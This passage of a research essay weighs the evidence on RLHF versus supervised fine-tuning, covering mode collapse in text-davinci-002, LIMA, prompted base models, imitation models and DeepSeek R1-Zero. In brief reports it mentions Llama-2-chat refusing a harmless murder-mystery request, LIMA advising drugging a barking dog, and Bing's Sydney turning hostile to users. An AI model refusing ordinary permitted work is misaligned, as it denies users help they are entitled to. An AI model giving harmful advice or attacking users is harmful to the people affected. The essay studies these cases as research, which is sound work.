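The confusion affected research. In 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that text-davinci-002 was far more predictable than GPT-3's base model, in a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". The post is now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model keeps producing the same few outputs when many others would be just as reasonable.

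When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it almost always replied that there was no one answer and that individuals had to decide for themselves. The base model's answers to the same question varied widely. text-davinci-002 often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. Janus had set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 1. That setting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the sameness came from the model.

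Janus then changed some words partway through an answer and let the model continue. The model usually worked the new words in for a sentence or so and then returned to nearly the same ending. Janus called such endings attractors and found none like them in the base model.

The clearest example involved random numbers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. The FeedME model strongly favoured 97. Across different prompts, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. When the prompt described rolling a fair die, it favoured the highest number. Its probabilities were fairly even only when the prompt looked like a Python session.

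Increasing the temperature didn't restore the base model's variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they followed the usual template until they broke down into nonsense. The most likely token was so much more probable than the rest that added randomness produced nonsense before it produced sensible alternatives.

Janus first suspected that the model had overfitted to a diplomatic way of handling controversial questions, but dropped this explanation after testing the model with fiction. In a story about a lawyer hired by an AI system, the narrator kept walking out almost as soon as the story began. OpenAI's training data probably contained few such stories, so a memorised stock answer didn't seem to explain the behaviour.

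RLHF looked like a better explanation, because reward tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. This had happened with the over-optimised summariser from OpenAI's 2020 experiment. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, told Janus about another case, a model that OpenAI had accidentally over-trained to produce positive text. It had apparently learned that wedding parties were the most positive thing it could describe, and it steered almost every prompt towards one.

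Then several sources told Janus that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. Janus changed the title, put a correction at the top and published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. In the correction, Janus admits not remembering how the assumption became an unquestioned fact. Janus had talked to dozens of people over several months about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected.

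The observations still hold after the correction, and they show that a model can become this narrow when its last stage of training uses only the SFT loss. Janus's first explanation also seems more plausible in hindsight. A filter that keeps only answers rated 7 out of 7 will favour any style that labelers like, and OpenAI had told its labelers to reward humility about what one knows. That could explain the answers about bugs, though it is hard to see why it would make a model prefer the number 97.

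### Comparing the base, FeedME and PPO models

The release of text-davinci-003 let researchers compare a FeedME model with a PPO model. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, Conmy and Millidge (2023) ran the random-number test on both models and on the base model.

They measured the entropy of the model's next token, which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread:

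$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. A model that gives each of the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 the same probability has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If it gives the number 97 a probability of 70% and splits the rest evenly among the other 100, the entropy is 2.87 bits. OpenAI's API didn't return every token's probability, so Conmy and Millidge added bars to their graphs to show how high the true entropy could be.

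Two of their prompts came from Janus's post. One was a plain question, and the other was a conversation in which a user asks a friendly AI assistant to think of a number. Two new prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, each about to print a random number.

The FeedME model seemed to collapse on both of Janus's prompts, but the PPO model didn't collapse to 97 on Janus's plain question. Across all four prompts, the base model didn't consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones. On a further prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. Conmy and Millidge later added that this result was weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer that prompt with a number in the range.

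They also retried the lawyer story on davinci, the GPT-3 base model, at a low temperature of 0.3. In six of the first ten continuations the narrator left, and three got stuck repeating themselves. So at least one of the behaviours that Janus found strange in text-davinci-002 doesn't require any fine-tuning, although a low temperature makes repetition more likely.

Conmy and Millidge had originally used davinci as the base model in the number tests too. They revised the post after commenters pointed out that both fine-tuned models came from code-davinci-002. This was the second time in a few months that uncertainty about what OpenAI had released affected the same line of research.

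Their theoretical argument is that the KL penalty should protect variety in RLHF, because a model that stays close to its reference must also have similar entropy. SFT normally has no such penalty. This is true, but how much protection it gives depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model begins with an even spread over the 101 numbers and moves to 70% on 97. The KL divergence is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{1/101}+0.3\log\frac{0.003}{1/101}\approx 2.6$$

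With $\beta$ at 0.02, as in the InstructGPT experiment, this would reduce the reward by only about 0.05 points. A reward model with even a slight liking for 97 could outweigh that. The reference is also usually the SFT model, so if SFT has already narrowed the answers, the penalty discourages RLHF from widening them again. (OpenAI hasn't said what penalty it used for text-davinci-003.)

One commenter, who had used these models to write poetry, strongly disagreed with the post's conclusion. The commenter found that text-davinci-003 had a much narrower range than text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-003 would rhyme when told not to, and none of its attempts at Japanese waka verse were usable, while text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily.

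The same commenter argued that the entropy of a single token can miss this kind of narrowing. A model may end every story with a wedding and still have many likely options for each word before that. Conmy and Millidge had tried to compare whole answers using OpenAI's embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that should be close together when the texts are similar. They gave up because the method placed similar answers far apart. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) later gave the commenter's concern some support, reporting that stories lose variety in their emotional arcs and openings even when developers use training methods designed to preserve diversity.

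Conmy and Millidge replied that they weren't denying mode collapse, only the claim that RLHF causes more of it than other fine-tuning does. After GPT-4 came out, they added that OpenAI's technical report showed lower entropy in that model after RLHF. A handful of prompts about random numbers is enough to reject the idea that RLHF always narrows a model and SFT doesn't, but not to rank the two methods. The post's summary therefore slightly overstates the evidence when it says that collapse occurs more in the FeedME model. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a later overview on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, still describes the loss of variety as a side effect of preference-learning methods such as RLHF, though it also mentions instruction-tuning.

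### Whether FeedME copied its narrowness from RLHF models

RLHF could still be indirectly responsible for text-davinci-002's behaviour. FeedME trains on answers written by models, and if those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have learned the behaviour from their answers.

A LessWrong user asked Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, where the rated answers came from. Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, which could have been RLHF models, SFT models trained only on human demonstrations, earlier FeedME models, or a combination.

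Conmy and Millidge consider this explanation unlikely, because text-davinci-003 is an RLHF model and doesn't show the collapse. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so it can't have supplied the answers. An older RLHF model with a cruder reward model might have produced a much narrower range of answers. Only OpenAI knows what was in the FeedME data, so outsiders can't settle the question.

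Human ratings determined which answers text-davinci-002 learned from, even if no RLHF model was involved, so comparing it with text-davinci-003 mostly compares two ways of using human judgments.

### The argument about ChatGPT

Christiano (2023) published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* about two months after ChatGPT launched. In it, he defended his earlier work against the charge that it had sped up AI development by making models more profitable. He argued in part that RLHF wasn't very important commercially yet, because imitation learning "works nearly as well" and developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder methods.

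Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused, because ChatGPT had just become a huge success and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Christiano answered that the head-to-head comparisons he had seen of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 suggested a real but modest difference. He thought other changes mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, while its earlier models were tools for developers. It had made the chatbot easy for anyone to try. And the public hadn't realised how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He believed the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues.

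Habryka thought this last claim was probably the crux. He argued that RLHF gives developers much more flexibility in what they can train a model to do. Producing good dialogues, he said, would have been far more painful and would have given OpenAI less control over details such as whether the model made controversial statements, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI had probably written supervised data for ChatGPT anyway, as it had for InstructGPT, and that such data gives developers finer control over behaviour than RLHF does. "It's just that supervised fine-tuning is worse," he added. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

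Christiano accepted that RLHF gives better results, but he and Habryka disagreed about how much better and how hard it would have been to achieve those results by imitation. They spent more of the exchange on how much ChatGPT had increased investment in AI. Habryka had estimated about $10 billion, which Christiano found unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total investment. After that, he was probably happy to agree. They didn't reach a similar agreement about dialogues.

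Habryka's claim that RLHF was nearly the only difference from GPT-3 is wrong, since OpenAI had also changed the base model, the training data and the interface. But Christiano's evidence has a problem as well. The FeedME model that did nearly as well as the PPO model had learned from answers that labelers rated highly, and perhaps from answers that RLHF models wrote. It supports the claim that developers who already have such ratings can do fairly well without PPO. Whether they could do as well with good dialogues and no ratings is a different question. In the InstructGPT experiment, where the SFT baseline learned from demonstrations alone, labelers preferred the RLHF model 73.4% of the time, which is hard to call modest. (As explained earlier, that baseline had seen few prompts like those in the test.)

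### The free interface, the stronger base model and the dialogue data

Another commenter attributed most of the excitement to the free, convenient chat interface and guessed that a journalist or investor would have been about as impressed by a model built from imitation and clever prompts. One user disagreed, having found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on its first day. The user acknowledged that poor prompts might have caused text-davinci-002's weak results.

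OpenAI's own staff didn't claim to know what made ChatGPT work. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on it. Leike told him that the team didn't understand what was driving its popularity. The article calls RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but the interviews support other explanations at least as much. John Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially from earlier models', but that it was more accessible and usable. According to Liam Fedus, OpenAI started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used similar methods, but added some conversational data, which had "a big positive impact".

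Fedus's remark supports Christiano's view that training for conversation mattered a lot, but not his view that SFT would have been enough, because Fedus didn't say whether the conversational data was demonstrations, comparisons or both. Leike described a large group of people comparing ChatGPT's responses, so at least some of the new data was probably the kind that RLHF uses.

The stronger base model can explain part of the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it can't explain why ChatGPT was so much more popular than text-davinci-002, because Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. RLHF alone can't easily explain the timing either. However, text-davinci-003 had been available for only a few days when ChatGPT launched, too short a time to tell whether an RLHF model without a chat interface would have become popular.

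Popularity is a bad measure of training methods. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The release was also the first time OpenAI had pitched one of these models to the general public, so that growth does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Better answers or fewer bad ones

One commenter offered what they called a "pretty uninformed" guess that RLHF and SFT might differ only modestly in producing good responses but more in avoiding bad ones. If so, Christiano and Habryka could both be partly right.

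Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported that ChatGPT was getting roughly 5 million visits a day two months after its launch. If each visit led to one answer, a model that gave a seriously embarrassing answer once in 1,000 times would give about 5,000 of them a day, and a model that did so once in 10,000 times would give about 500. A company might be willing to release only the second model, yet labelers comparing a few hundred ordinary answers from each would probably rate the two about equal.

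Another commenter pointed out that the worst answers matter very little to someone who generates five and keeps the best one.

There is some evidence that preference training taught ChatGPT to avoid certain answers. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had "automatically learned refusal behavior" from its training on human preferences. Leike said that nobody had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but that it emerged in training and the raters ranked it highly. This is unusually direct testimony that human ratings produced a behaviour, though SFT could easily have taught the phrase to another model once it existed.

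RLHF reduces bad answers only if labelers see them and mark them down. When asked to be offensive, InstructGPT was more offensive than GPT-3, even though it had been trained with RLHF.

Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which often called itself Sydney and was hostile to some users, provided a natural test. Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a chatbot needed RLHF, not just SFT, to make money.

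A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA model didn't, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but was sceptical, and offered to bet that Microsoft couldn't fix the problem with more supervised training alone. Sydney also faced attacks that ChatGPT didn't, because it searched the web and some users were deliberately planting pages for it to find.

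The case shows that tests on ordinary tasks can miss failures that matter a great deal to a company. It is weak evidence about RLHF because it relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model.

### What a comparison of released models can establish

Released models can disprove general claims. A FeedME model's strong preference for 97 shows that a model can be this narrow without reinforcement learning in its final stage of training. The PPO model's more even answers to the same question show that RLHF does not always make a model this narrow. Both conclusions hold even if the two models differ in other ways.

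Measuring the effect of RLHF requires two models that differ only, or almost only, in whether they were trained with it. text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 share a base model, but their training data may differ. OpenAI warned in its model index that models trained by the same method might have used different data, because it generally used the best datasets available at the time. text-davinci-003 also went through SFT on demonstrations before PPO, and possibly through FeedME as well. If it writes better dialogue than text-davinci-002, the cause could be PPO, newer demonstrations, more ratings or an extra stage of training. Testing more prompts would measure the difference between the models more precisely, but it wouldn't separate those causes.

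Newer data might make RLHF look better than it is. But if RLHF models wrote many of the FeedME answers, text-davinci-002 would already have some of the benefit of RLHF, and the comparison would understate RLHF's importance.

A commenter on Janus's correction suggested solving the problem by training several models by different methods on known data. Only OpenAI could have done this for GPT-3.5. Soon after Conmy and Millidge published their comparison, OpenAI began removing access to code-davinci-002, so outsiders could no longer even compare the fine-tuned models with their base model.

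## Assistants trained with one stage left out

In February 2023, Meta made its LLaMA base models available to researchers outside OpenAI, which let them train their own comparison models. Many researchers left out RLHF and found that SFT alone could produce a convincing assistant. Fewer have run reinforcement learning with little or no SFT before it.

These experiments can bear on whether a stage is necessary, whether the other is sufficient by itself, or which route is cheapest.

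### An assistant from 1,000 examples

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from an academic collection. The Stack Exchange examples were all top answers with a score of at least 10 from readers' votes. Their own answers followed a uniform pattern, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

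Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Bard's 58% and text-davinci-003's 65%. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time, but LIMA beat text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

LIMA shows that 1,000 demonstrations can be enough to produce an assistant that people prefer to one particular RLHF model. But the two assistants had different base models, and the researchers didn't train an RLHF version of LIMA, so it is unknown how much RLHF would have added.

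LIMA's training data make it better evidence than most SFT-only models. People wrote the answers it was fine-tuned on, and its base model, LLaMA, came out less than three months after ChatGPT, so the pretraining text probably contained little chatbot output. Human preferences entered through Stack Exchange votes, but those votes rated other people's answers, and the researchers didn't have to collect them.

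Smaller experiments suggest that choosing the examples well mattered more than having many. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score ChatGPT gave a 7B model by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data didn't help.

LIMA's training set contained no multi-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it stopped following instructions within three exchanges. After the researchers retrained it with 30 added dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. It seems unlikely that 30 examples could have taught the model to converse if it had no ability to do so already.

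Zhou and colleagues explain these results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and further training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for this further training.

LIMA was less dependable than its average answer suggests. When the researchers checked 50 answers themselves, 25 were excellent and 6 failed. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When asked what to slip into a barking dog's food, it suggested Benadryl and described the available tablets. The training set had only 13 examples of declining a request, and more might have helped. Zhou and colleagues accept that LIMA isn't as robust as a commercial product.

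### How much tuning changes the text

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the style claim more directly by comparing tuned models with their base models token by token. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

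Meta trained Llama-2-chat with SFT and RLHF. Of the tokens the 7B version chose, 77.7% were also ranked first by the base model, and another 14.5% were ranked second or third. The rest mostly reflected style or caution, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and the numbers that begin a list. The two models differed most near the start of an answer and less as it went on.

The same test gave similar results for two SFT-only models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct. In both of these and in the RLHF-trained model, fewer than 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices, and many of those tokens were the same words across models. By this measure, the shift from the base model was small with or without RLHF.

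The measure can understate the effect of tuning. In a 200-token answer, 22.3% of tokens is about 45 places where the base model would have chosen differently. The test corrects each of these choices before moving on, but a base model writing alone would continue from its own choice. If the tuned model begins with "sorry" and the base model wouldn't, that one token can determine whether the answer is a refusal or a page of instructions.

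Looking only at ranks also hides changes in probability. A token that rises from 30% to 99% counts as unshifted if it was already the base model's first choice, so a model could lose most of its variety without any tokens being counted as shifted. The results are good evidence that the base model has much of the relevant knowledge, but they don't show that tuning has a small effect on what users see.

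### Getting an assistant by prompting

If tuning mainly selects a style, a good prompt should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example exchanges, and tested it on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. The averages are out of 5.

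| Base model | Simple template | Three-example prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better than the developers' own fine-tuning. Prompting also improved safety. The 7B Llama-2 model's safety score rose from 1.57 with the simple template to 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight. The fully tuned version scored 5.00, but it may have been too cautious, since the 70B version refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

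This is evidence that a strong base model needs neither stage to give ordinary users answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Prompting is also far cheaper to set up than training, and a developer can process the fixed prompt once and reuse the result. But Lin and colleagues say fine-tuning may still be needed for coding, mathematics and agents, and the open models they tested were weak at coding and mathematics.

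The wording of the examples mattered a lot. The 7B Llama-2 model averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples. To improve them, the researchers added features they had noticed in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, such as an engaging opening, a detailed list and a closing summary. They suggest that ChatGPT's tendency to use lists came from its reward model. If that is right, the prompt conveyed some of the human preferences that ChatGPT had learned through RLHF, without any further training.

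### When raters reward the style

All these scores depend on judges who may be easy to impress. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. At first, the researchers were surprised by how good the models seemed.

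On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers, the 13B LLaMA model scored 20 before training on imitation data and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Its scores on coding and general knowledge didn't improve either. More imitation data made little difference or lowered the scores, but a larger base model raised them.

The models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

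The fall in factual scores may overstate the loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match, and the researchers suspect that conversational training data conflict with such benchmarks. When they instead trained the 13B model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT, its score rose to 27. SFT can improve performance on a narrow task if the data cover it.

This paper's experiments don't test whether assistants need RLHF, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap to ChatGPT's much stronger base model. They expect that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another assistant's persona and behaviour. They found that SFT on a moderate number of conversations was enough to copy style but not to make up for weaker pretraining. This result doesn't suggest that RLHF would have supplied the missing knowledge.

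Crowd workers missed confident errors when judging the imitation models, which weakens the evaluations of LIMA and of prompted models. The crowd workers who judged LIMA could have missed such errors too. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when judging the imitation models, so using it as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Claims that SFT or prompting "matches" RLHF are therefore strongest for tone and layout, where a judge's impression is a reasonable measure.

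### Letting the judge write the demonstrations

OpenAI's experiments gave RLHF much more information about the judges' preferences than they gave SFT. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), comes close to a comparison without this imbalance, with language models in place of people. It tests whether a strong model is more useful for comparing answers or for writing them.

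At the time, many open models were trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, then with preference optimisation on GPT-4's judgments. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this process with several base models. They used 10% of their prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO, then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with text-davinci-003's on 805 instructions. Because GPT-4 both supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers, the test should have favoured preference optimisation.

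Adding GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers improved results, often by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better for every base model, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that gave little or no further benefit. The results were much the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

They conclude that the preference stage had mostly been making up for a weak teacher. One explanation is that preference training can promote good answers only if the data contain some. They illustrate this with an invented problem with 100 possible answers. The student's answers centre on the 40th percentile for quality and the teacher's on the 80th. Feedback improves the student's answers, but they rarely reach the teacher's level, so copying the teacher works better.

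This explanation fits the first comparison better than the second. In the second, one answer in each DPO pair came from GPT-4, so the preference data did contain high-quality answers, but DPO still added little. The base model's limits may have mattered more. The 7B Mistral model reached a win rate of 68.5% when trained on comparisons of Llama's answers, close to the 71.1% it reached with comparisons of its own answers. Llama reached only 45.0% with comparisons of its own answers and 47.6% with comparisons of Mistral's.

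The study is mainly relevant to the cost of training data. If a strong model is available as a teacher, having it write answers can be simpler and cheaper than having it compare them, because reading two answers to compare them may take more computation than writing one. With people, comparisons usually cost less than written answers, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to RLHF. They also point out that people paid to write many demonstrations may not produce detailed answers, even if they prefer such answers when shown them.

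The second stage was DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, so the study doesn't show what reinforcement learning on newly generated answers would have added.

### Where the good demonstrations came from

The supervised data in these studies often came from models that had been trained on preferences. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude as teachers, and Anthropic had trained Claude by reinforcement learning with feedback from a model. Lin and colleagues wrote their own examples but imitated ChatGPT's style.

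Like other distillation results, these show that not every assistant needs its own RLHF stage, but they don't show that developers could have managed without RLHF altogether.

Strong and weak teachers also differ in more than RLHF. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as the teacher improved the students in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, but OpenAI had used RLHF on both models, so GPT-4's greater ability is the more obvious explanation. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would train one student on a teacher's answers from before RLHF and another on the same teacher's answers from after it. If the two students were equally good, RLHF would have added little to the value of the teacher's demonstrations.

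LIMA largely avoids the problem, and its results are encouraging for SFT, but they don't show that human demonstrations can replace RLHF at the level of the best models. LIMA describes writing such examples as laborious and hard to scale. Thousands more excellent answers might have closed the gap to Claude and GPT-4, or the gap might have come from the base model, in which case more answers of any kind wouldn't have helped much.

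### How the style claim stands now

Later work suggests that the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is roughly right about tone, layout and many refusals, but wrong if it means that training after pretraining can change only style.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of a tuned model's training that it classes as superficial and gives only that part to the base model. This reproduced the tuned model's gains on safety and toxicity, but the base model still trailed the tuned model on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its token probabilities also never fully matched the tuned model's.

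Research on the amount of training data points to a similar conclusion. According to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that improvements in format and style levelled off after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. The 2026 paper's own experiments trained a one-billion-parameter model in two stages. A little SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. Because the reward came from checkable answers, these experiments are evidence about verifiable-reward training and provide little evidence about RLHF. The model was also very small, and the paper only hypothesizes that larger ones will need even less SFT.

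Part of the dispute comes from the word "superficial", which had no exact definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes one based on the length of computer programs. For a given task, its measure can be written as

$$C_\tau(M)=\min\big\{\,|p| \;:\; \text{program } p \text{, with access to model } M \text{, scores at least } \tau\,\big\}$$

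Here $|p|$ is the length of the program and $\tau$ is the target score. The hypothesis is then that access to a pretrained model makes the shortest successful program far shorter for many difficult tasks. A program can be a prompt, a small change to the model's parameters or a set of training examples. Lin and colleagues' prompt is 671 words long, or roughly 4 kilobytes of plain text.

The paper estimates this length for mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, and finds that programs of a few kilobytes can bring pretrained models to strong performance on all three. Results from checkpoints at different points in training show that pretraining made strong performance possible, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training reduced the length needed to less than a kilobyte.

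This version of the claim is easier to defend because it allows post-training to matter a great deal. It is also compatible with the gap in mathematics, since a short program may change how a model reasons as well as how it writes. But a program's length doesn't indicate how hard it is to find, which could take a few hand-picked examples or a long run of reinforcement learning. The definition therefore can't settle whether SFT is sufficient or RLHF is necessary, though it supports the view that each stage relies heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

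### RLHF without a set of demonstrations

Researchers tried reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning before LIMA. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a pretrained GPT-2, and the resulting summariser mostly copied from its input. Three years later, Anthropic trained a general assistant in a similar order, with much better results. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that their fine-tuning "occurs purely through RL", in contrast to InstructGPT.

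They didn't start from a bare base model, however. They first used context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it already behaves with one. If $C$ is the prompt, $\pi_0$ the base model and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid C,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the text that follows the prompt. The model imitates itself, so the only demonstrations involved are the ones in $C$. Lin and colleagues describe that prompt as 14 examples of about 7,000 tokens in total. Bai and colleagues regard the procedure as much closer to prompting than to a supervised stage, and they report that the result performs about as well as the prompted base model.

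The 52B context-distilled model was good enough for collecting preferences. Crowd workers chatted with it, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when they were trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic gathered about 86,000 comparisons this way. It then collected about 54,000 more using best-of-n sampling with a preference model (its name for a reward model), mostly with 16 samples, and 22,000 from RLHF models updated roughly weekly.

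The RLHF Book argues that RLHF needs a model with some ability to follow instructions. That still holds for Anthropic's models, which got this ability from the prompt, but they show that developers don't need thousands of human demonstrations to provide it. The approach also didn't damage the larger models' general abilities the way OpenAI had seen with plain PPO. On standard language tests, the 13B and 52B models did better than their base models when given no worked examples, and equally well when given some. The smaller models got worse.

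Anthropic also hired professional writers to write high-quality assistant replies, and crowd workers preferred the final RLHF model's replies about 57% of the time. An SFT model that imitated those writers perfectly would presumably have lost to the RLHF model at the same rate. This is a fairly direct argument that RLHF can improve on the available demonstrations. Bai and colleagues advise caution, because the test may not represent real tasks and nobody was trying to expose the model's weaknesses. The writers may also have been aiming for something other than what crowd workers like.

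The study shows that a capable RLHF assistant can be trained without a demonstration dataset. It can't show whether leaving out demonstrations is cheaper or better overall. That would require training a second model with demonstrations and the same comparisons.

### Reasoning without a supervised stage

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further in 2025 and used neither a demonstration stage nor context distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning directly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A short template told the model that it was an assistant and should reason before answering. Programs checked its answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer between the right markers.

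For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared their rewards. The push on answer $i$ depended on

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from correctness on that question. So the base model must sometimes answer correctly for training to begin.

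On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, which involved about 5.3 million answers. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. The model's reasoning became much longer, and it increasingly stopped to check its work or try another approach, although DeepSeek hadn't given it examples of doing so.

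R1-Zero shows that SFT isn't necessary for a large gain in reasoning, at least with a strong base model and problems that a program can mark. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions could even have held the model back, because they often leave out useful checking and reflection. But R1-Zero wasn't a good assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, none of which its reward covered.

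DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, whose training started with supervised fine-tuning and continued through further stages. The table covers three of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. IF-Eval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model to judge answers and corrects for their length.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
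|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiable-reward training only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning, partly with reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 Dev1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so its lower mathematics score doesn't mean that SFT erased what R1-Zero had learned. The comparison does show that SFT can teach basic assistant behaviour from few examples. After SFT on a few thousand, R1 Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, which had trained on millions of its own answers, because R1-Zero's training didn't reward following instructions. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, which reduced language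 mixing but slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on some tests, including a Chinese mathematics competition (88.1 against 78.8).

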